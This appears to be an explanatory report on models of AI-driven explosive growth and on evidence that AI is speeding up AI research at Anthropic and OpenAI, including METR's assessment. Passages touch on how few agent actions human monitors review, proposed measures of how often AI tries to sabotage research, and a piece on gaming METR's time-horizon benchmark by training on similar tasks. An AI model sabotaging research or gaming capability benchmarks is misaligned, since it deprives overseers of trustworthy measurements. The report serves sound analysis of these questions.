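Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is still possible despite these bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This condition is much harder to meet than reaching 13% once. It depends on how quickly AI becomes able to do the remaining work, which their formula takes as given.

In an earlier model, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones assumed that AI takes over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. If tasks are complements, growth in the model settles at a higher but steady rate. This is because the same number of researchers concentrates on ever fewer tasks, which has a similar effect to hiring more researchers each year. For growth to keep accelerating, automation would have to speed up or eventually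 cover every task. They added that economists don't know enough about how automation responds to research to say whether growth will settle or keep accelerating.

They also showed that an explosion doesn't require complete automation if the elasticity is 1, as in the basic version of the later model. In one example, AI does half the tasks in production and half in research, and growth explodes if better ideas raise output strongly enough. But the example assumes that ideas get harder to find much more slowly than Bloom and colleagues measured for the economy as a whole. The later model still produces a low threshold with those less favourable figures because it treats chips and AI software separately.

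Aghion and colleagues raise two objections that would remain even if AI did every task. One is that ideas get harder to find, which β already measures. The other is that some essential inputs barely improve. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits. If output needs both computing and energy, faster computing alone eventually stops increasing it.

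### Jones and Tonetti's slower acceleration

Charles Jones, who devised the standard research equation, has since tried to measure how much bottlenecks matter. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Part of their evidence is that computers' share of income in the American private business sector fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if computing complements other work. If it could easily replace other inputs, businesses would probably have spent a growing share of their money on it.

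Even enormous productivity gains in one part of the economy can raise total output only slightly. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all its tasks infinitely productive would raise output by less than 2%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for a third of the economy, would raise output by about 18%. Both calculations hold everything else fixed, so they leave out the feedback through research. They are a good reason to doubt that much better software alone would transform the economy, but they aren't evidence about whether it could speed up its own development.

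The full model includes that feedback, and its results depend on how fast machines improve. If they improve at the rate seen across private business over the past seventy years, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

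Like Davidson and colleagues, they find a threshold at 1 for the strength of feedback. They estimate 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry. Even 0.95 implies growth of 19% a year in the very long run, if human tasks dwindle towards zero and the population keeps growing by 1% a year, but the economy would take well over a century to reach that rate. A value of 0.90 would imply only 9%, so the slow start is a much safer prediction than the eventual growth rate.

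The history of automation behind these estimates is uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list important tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They also label their numbers preliminary.

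The blogger Bayesian Investor disputes the choice of bottleneck and expects much faster growth. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity between tasks stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If robots can do a typical person's physical work by about 2030, as Bayesian Investor expects, growth could be at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in a later version of Jones's fastest scenario. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they can't show much effect from recent AI. But the forecast assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. Even if robots replaced human labour, energy or raw materials could become the new weak links. Explosive growth would still require machines that could produce more of whatever had become scarce.

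Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to these weak links. But these two models also treat research differently. Jones and Tonetti use a single stock of ideas that improves every kind of machine, with diminishing returns close to those for the whole economy. Davidson and colleagues let AI improve the chips and software it runs on, where ideas have been much easier to find. Weak links could constrain nursing and construction much more than chip design. In that case, AI might improve rapidly for years before ordinary output changed much.

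### Building the chips

The combined condition has no term for how long it takes to build a factory or a power plant. These delays don't change whether the sum is above 1, but they can greatly slow the pace. Suppose each round of investment and research returns 1.33% more AI labour for every 1% put in. The gain per round then grows tenfold in about eight rounds. That takes eight years if each round lasts one year, but 24 if construction stretches each round to three years. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, Ord's argument rules out infinite growth at any date.

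Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulator of the whole economy, deals with construction more directly. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and software, which together determine effective compute (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms). More effective compute lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of that output funds further investment. The loop therefore raises the automated share of tasks, whereas that share is an input to Davidson and colleagues' basic condition.

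*GATE* distinguishes between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it. Larger training runs increase the range of tasks AI can do, while more compute for running models mainly increases the number of AI workers. The two are partly interchangeable. In one example, a model that can use 100 times as much compute on a difficult task performs like one trained with ten times as much compute. This substitution has limits, so AI cannot do some tasks until someone trains a larger model.

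Rapid expansion is expensive in the simulator. One AI chip may cost about $30,000, but if the whole world tries to buy far more chips at once, each one costs more because factories and suppliers can't expand quickly. Chips also lose their value fast, which would slow an explosion. It would eventually end because hardware and software can only become so efficient, and the heat from computing limits how much the world can use.

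Other assumptions make *GATE* more optimistic. In its standard version, a single planner with perfect foresight makes every investment that is worthwhile for society. Real investors don't know how capable the next model will be, and competitors can copy much of what a company's research discovers. Optional settings account for both problems. *GATE* also leaves out data shortages and assumes that a better algorithm is equally useful at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be wrong for the most important algorithms. However, it also leaves out all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, which makes it less optimistic.

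None of these models includes a government that refuses a permit for a power plant, or a war that cuts off the supply of chips. Such events would weaken the combined loop more than the software loop, because the combined loop relies heavily on hardware.

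## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth depends on how much research AI has taken over from people. Nobody has measured that share as their formula requires, but Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how their staff use AI. By August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and OpenAI's coding agents ran for about three times as many hours as its researchers worked. The gain in research speed is harder to measure and probably much smaller than these figures might imply. One analysis suggests that an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code made research less than twice as fast.

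### Anthropic's figures

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged (approved and added to its shared codebase). By May 2026, Anthropic put the share at more than 80%, counting only merged lines that its software could trace to Claude. This count is conservative because the software misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

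In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a broader measure that covers all of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from staff records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

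Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

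The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may be partly due to where the threshold for "leading" was set. If many tasks were just below it, a modest improvement in Claude could move them all above it at once. Claude also rated its own contribution, so a consistent error in its judgement would affect the whole index.

Judging by Anthropic's monitoring figures, people check very few of the agents' individual actions. In August, its agents made more than a billion decisions, and a system that screens actions in advance blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection and passes roughly 50 of them to people. This is monitoring in Drexler's sense, so it need not slow research much.

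### OpenAI's figures

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. The median had been close to zero in February and about $150 in June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that it jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers were using as much as $23,000 worth a day by November.

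OpenAI also compared working hours and found that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents had run for less time than people worked. But running time doesn't measure achievement, since three agents could spend all day on the same bug without fixing it. OpenAI's figures also cover everyone in its research organisation, including managers and the people who build its computing systems.

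In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI had much more compute by then, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

The company says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

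### Why more AI work doesn't mean equally faster research

Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. If she now writes 20 and Claude writes 80, AI's share is 80% but the total hasn't changed. If she still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, AI's share is also 80%, but the total is five times as large.

Lines of code per person at Anthropic have risen eightfold, so the lines not traced to Claude could amount to as many as 160 for every 100 that people used to write. Staff are unlikely to be typing more than before, so many of those lines probably came from Claude or other software too. The 80% figure therefore probably understates how far AI has taken over coding, and it doesn't measure how much the extra code is worth.

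Some of the extra work is worth much less than the time it would have taken a person. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on those errors, so Anthropic didn't save four years of work. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise.

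The 26% figure can't be converted directly into a speed-up either. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller because supervising Claude takes time, or larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

### From eight times the code to less than twice the speed

Anthropic reports that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) started from this figure and tried to estimate how much the extra code had sped up Anthropic's research. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

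In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of

U = M^β

M is the growth in code, here 8, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. (This β is unrelated to ideas getting harder to find.) If they spent half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The model assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked considered reasonable. At 30%, U would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3.

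The elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work, σ, has surprisingly little effect on U. If the two are complements, researchers spend less time on code once they can write it faster, so an eightfold increase in code implies a very large speed-up. This also leaves them far more time for other work. At σ = 0.5, coding is 23 times as fast as before and takes 17% of their time, and U is 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend more time on it, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the extra code. At σ = 2, coding is 4.8 times as fast and takes 83% of their time, and U is 2.91.

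Kwa's calculation also gives some evidence about bottlenecks. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled, because the non-coding half of the job would have taken up all the available time. An eightfold rise rules this out if researchers write only code that helps their research, but they might not. Kwa notes that coding with AI can be fun, and that people at METR now produce a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing a project's dependencies.

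He considers two further corrections. AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code, which lowers U to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they couldn't (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold instead of eightfold.

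But wordier code probably doesn't explain most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and then to 8 times, although Kwa's impression is that the newer models were not much wordier.

AI progress depends on compute as well as researchers' output. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress speeds up by a factor of U^0.55 if compute stays the same. The last column of the table applies this formula to each case.

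| Assumption about the extra code | Gain per researcher | Speed-up in AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI speeds up important code less | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

The exponent of 0.55 may be too high. If labour supplies only a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the overall speed-up falls to 1.4 times even in the first row. But the table also assumes that AI doesn't help with reading results, planning experiments or writing. If AI made these tasks, which are half of the job, 1.3 times as fast, the gain per researcher in the first row would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

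Kwa's own best guess is that AI makes each researcher about 2.5 times as productive, which by the formula makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Estimates vary widely on how much researcher productivity would have to rise for progress to double. Greenblatt's formula gives 3.5 times. The guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is about 5 times. Anthropic suggested that the gain would have to be roughly ten times what it had observed, or about 40 times, which Redwood Research finds very hard to believe. With estimates this far apart, even a perfect measurement of staff productivity would leave the effect on progress uncertain.

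### Surveys and controlled trials

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain would make progress 2.1 times as fast. That conflicts with Anthropic's statement a month later, unless the poll estimate is too high or the formula overstates the speedup.

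METR's 2025 trial is the main reason to distrust such answers. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Kwa attributes part of this error to inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff.

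The trial tested early-2025 models, and its main result is now out of date. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models do speed developers up materially, but METR can't tell exactly how much because the trial method no longer works well. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the raw results probably understate the gain. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time they take on any one task no longer measures their output. In a METR survey that Kwa cites, engineers and researchers estimated their own gain at about twofold on average, but this relies on the same kind of self-assessment that failed in 2025.

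Surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, released in May 2026, criticised an earlier survey of 16 Anthropic staff, which the company had used as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. Respondents estimated the chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%.

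Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR pointed out that this total counted one person's missing answer as a "no". The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on evidence other than Anthropic's survey, including its own tests. It also objected that the survey asked the wrong question by focusing on whether AI could replace a whole researcher. AI could greatly accelerate progress by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction, and the survey could miss this.

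### What AI does well and where it fails

AI does best when someone has already defined the goal and a computer can measure success. Anthropic's test of making training code faster is one example, and fixing technical problems is another. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours, a task the company estimates would have taken a person two or three days. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now come to the sessions some teams hold to help with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

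Agents can also design experiments for an open problem if people supply a way to score the answer. In April 2026, Anthropic reported giving Claude agents the problem of getting a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one reliably. The score was the share of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

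Anthropic has also tested how well its models judge what to try next. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had followed an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answers from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had instead chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

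People also still make most of the decisions. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a very small part of its agents' output in August, although every category of work had grown since January. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. An AI system judged which tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the results may not apply to research that is hard to check.

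OpenAI published newer results in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Udinmwen reports that agents working without help completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The weakness at inference matters because Tadepalli's simulations suggested that the cost of running models was the more likely obstacle to an explosion. Agents can apparently make a small training program dozens of times faster but still struggle with the large, complicated software that companies use.

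### Measures that would reveal a real speed-up

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures. Six mainly concern oversight, such as how often AI tries to sabotage research and which actions it may take without approval. The table lists the other eight. Some of the problems in its last column come from the evidence above.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
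|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Whether progress itself is getting faster | More staff or chips can also speed it up |
| Trials comparing people, AI, and people with AI | How much AI adds on the same tasks | Results depend on the tasks and on people's skill |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work AI has taken over | Time saved may go to low-value work |
| How a company divides its compute | Whether AI labour is growing | Agents can run for hours and achieve little |
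| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing people | It also rises when chips get more expensive |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether companies need fewer people | Companies may hire more people as each achieves more |
| AI scores on research tests | What AI may soon be able to do | Real research is messier than the tests |
| Staff surveys | Where people find AI useful | People misjudge their own speed |

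Only the first measure, the compute needed to reach a fixed score, tracks progress directly. If that compute used to halve every eight months and now halves every four, software progress has doubled in speed. To work out how much of the speedup is due to AI, a company would also have to estimate how fast progress would have been with the same staff and chips but no AI. That is why Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together. For example, faster efficiency gains while the number of researchers and the supply of chips held steady would be much better evidence of AI's contribution than a rise in the amount of code.

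OpenAI's November publication covers some of these measures, including how researchers divide their time and how the cost of agents compares with that of staff. But companies have reasons to keep the most informative figures secret. When METR assessed Anthropic's progress in November, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect sensitive figures, such as how companies divide their compute, possibly as industry-wide totals.

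## Has AI progress itself sped up?

AI models appear to be improving faster than they used to. The speed of improvement is a more direct test of the technical feedback loop than the amount of code researchers produce, since they can produce more code without producing better models any sooner. The length of tasks AI can complete has grown faster since 2023, and METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It is harder to show that AI caused the change, because a company can also speed up progress by buying more chips, hiring more people or finding a better way to train models. METR credits AI with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but the public can't see most of the evidence.

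### The speed-up of 2024

To measure time horizons, METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes one eight-hour task, which is to make a Python program run faster by using a graphics chip. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not AI, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish that task in minutes.

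From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days, or 3.6-fold a year. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, or 6.9-fold a year. Because these periods overlap, the difference between the rates before and after 2023 is larger than the difference between these two figures. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) showed early signs of the change, with a steeper trend for 2024 and 2025 alone. On a separate set of real programming tasks, the horizon doubled in under three months, although the task lengths were only people's estimates.

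Progress on several other measures sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links the timing to the 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

AI help probably didn't cause that change. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst points out that it came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He suspects the change came from companies rapidly expanding new training methods from a very small base, which can't continue for long. For example, a company that devotes 1% of its training compute to a new method can increase that share at most a hundredfold. After that, the compute used for the method can grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

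Progress therefore sped up sharply once without much help from AI, so a second speed-up is not by itself evidence of a feedback loop.

### When models outgrow the test

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, but only about 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. Two months later, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Anthropic quotes METR as saying this was "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks.

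The estimate becomes unreliable at that point because the curve has to extend beyond the longest tasks tested. Suppose that the odds of success halve each time tasks get twice as long, and that a model completes eight out of ten 16-hour tasks. Its odds at 16 hours are 4 to 1, so the curve reaches even odds two doublings later, which gives a horizon of 64 hours. If the model had completed one more of the ten tasks, its horizon would be 144 hours, more than twice as long.

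A small number of tasks also makes the measure easier to manipulate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that published descriptions show what many of the tasks involve, and that only 14 tasks cover one part of the range. A company could train its model on similar problems, such as cybersecurity contests, and raise the model's time horizon without making it much better at other work.

Composite indexes reduce this problem by combining many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score, according to Todd. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, which includes internal tests and probably gives more weight to coding and agentic tasks.

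### The jump in spring 2026

On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months of progress in two months. But one model can establish little about a trend, and Anthropic's estimate of the speedup depends heavily on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. The estimate is 1.9-fold if it began with Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, a few months later.

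Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. A company can bring future progress forward by training a much larger model, but it can't keep increasing model size that quickly. But one outside guess at the compute used to train Mythos was close to the industry's long-run trend, so the model may have been unusually large only by Anthropic's standards.

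Help from AI seemed too weak to explain the jump. Todd cited an estimate that AI had made researchers 1.6 times as productive, which he thought would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify, and confidently attributed those gains to human research. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the older, slower trend. That fits the idea that model size caused the jump, though Mythos had also had little time to help with Opus 4.7.

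### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment drew on much better data. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

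METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

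*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. It argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But a jump could still explain part of the result. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits METR's graph well.

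| How the pace is estimated | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses of the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's fit, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes mostly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these fit the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

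Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's models may therefore not be improving twice as fast at messier work.

Together, these results make some acceleration at Anthropic likely. They are weaker evidence that the pace has doubled, and they don't show that the whole industry has sped up as much.

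### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. It called this judgement substantially uncertain.

If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which happens to match Kwa's estimate.

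There is little published evidence on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. METR also found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

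In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of AI progress by itself. If better software and more training compute each normally supply half the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

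If labour and experimental compute matter equally for software progress, tripling its speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she guesses that researchers now need to be about ten times as productive as they would be without AI.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their average gain at about 12-fold, which is close to Cotra's figure. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Kwa's estimate was only 2.5-fold. By Cotra's method, a 2.5-fold gain would make software progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

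These estimates could all be roughly right if AI became much more useful between June, when Kwa's data end, and October. Otherwise, either AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks or researchers' labour matters more than Cotra assumes.

The redacted evidence might settle this. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, measures from intermediate stages of development, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe them publicly. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

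METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not end the argument. Estimates of algorithmic progress would still be especially useful, since they could show whether Anthropic was getting more from the same compute. Brinsa quotes METR as admitting that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

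Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

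METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's criticism is fair, because reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With a range that wide, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2, and a plain "not yet" gives readers a false impression of precision.

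Anthropic said in its first amended share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it said in a second amendment to the prospectus that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on the performance of its existing models.

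Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The November statement is therefore mainly a forecast. It deserves some weight because Anthropic has seen the redacted data, but it isn't a second measurement that confirms METR's.

### One step or the start of many?

A doubled pace could be a one-off speed-up or the start of sustained acceleration. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year on the new trend. If that rate holds, the index will rise by about 14.5 points in the next six months and 29 in a year. If the rate instead doubles smoothly over the year, the index will rise by about 17 points in six months and 42 in a year.

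The difference after six months would be less than 3 points. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, models that appear to be different versions of the same system differ by more than 1.5 points. Six months of data might therefore not be enough to tell whether progress has sped up, but a year of data probably would be if the acceleration was this strong.

Another year of progress at twice the old speed would suggest that AI's contribution was still growing, though not fast enough to speed progress up further. Cotra's point about easy ideas implies that if AI's contribution stayed fixed, and compute and staff kept growing as before, the pace would gradually fall back towards its old rate.

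To separate these cases, researchers need to date each model from when staff could first use it, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. They also need to know how much compute was used to train it. If models of the same size still score above the old trend, larger training runs can't be the whole explanation. Similar acceleration at other companies would make it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to Anthropic's scores.

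A company could test the cause more directly by limiting some randomly chosen research teams to older AI models for a few months, then comparing how much each team improved the same training software. This would show how much the newer models helped on that work, although the company would have to accept slower progress from those teams.

Better tests are necessary too. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get most of the answers right. An index made from such benchmarks could level off even while the models' progress kept accelerating.

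## How fast and how far could the acceleration go?

Anthropic may be improving its models at twice the old rate, but an intelligence explosion would be a much larger change. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Under other assumptions, the tenfold rise could take as little as a few months, take much longer, or never happen.

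### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI. The average is 1.40 for λ, the exponent relating research labour to the speed of progress, and 1.01 for β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing λ by β gives an r of about 1.4. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does today, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress is ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months.

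The calculation leaves out any shortage of chips or data. If fixed compute brings r below 1, which seems likely unless AI researchers learn much more from each experiment, the pace never reaches ten times today's. But it also leaves out the jump in speed a company might get from switching to an automated workforce. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, the pace would reach ten times today's in less than four months.

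The λ of 1.40 is implausibly high, since researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The table keeps r the same and lowers λ.

| λ | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.5 | 44 months | 15 million-fold |
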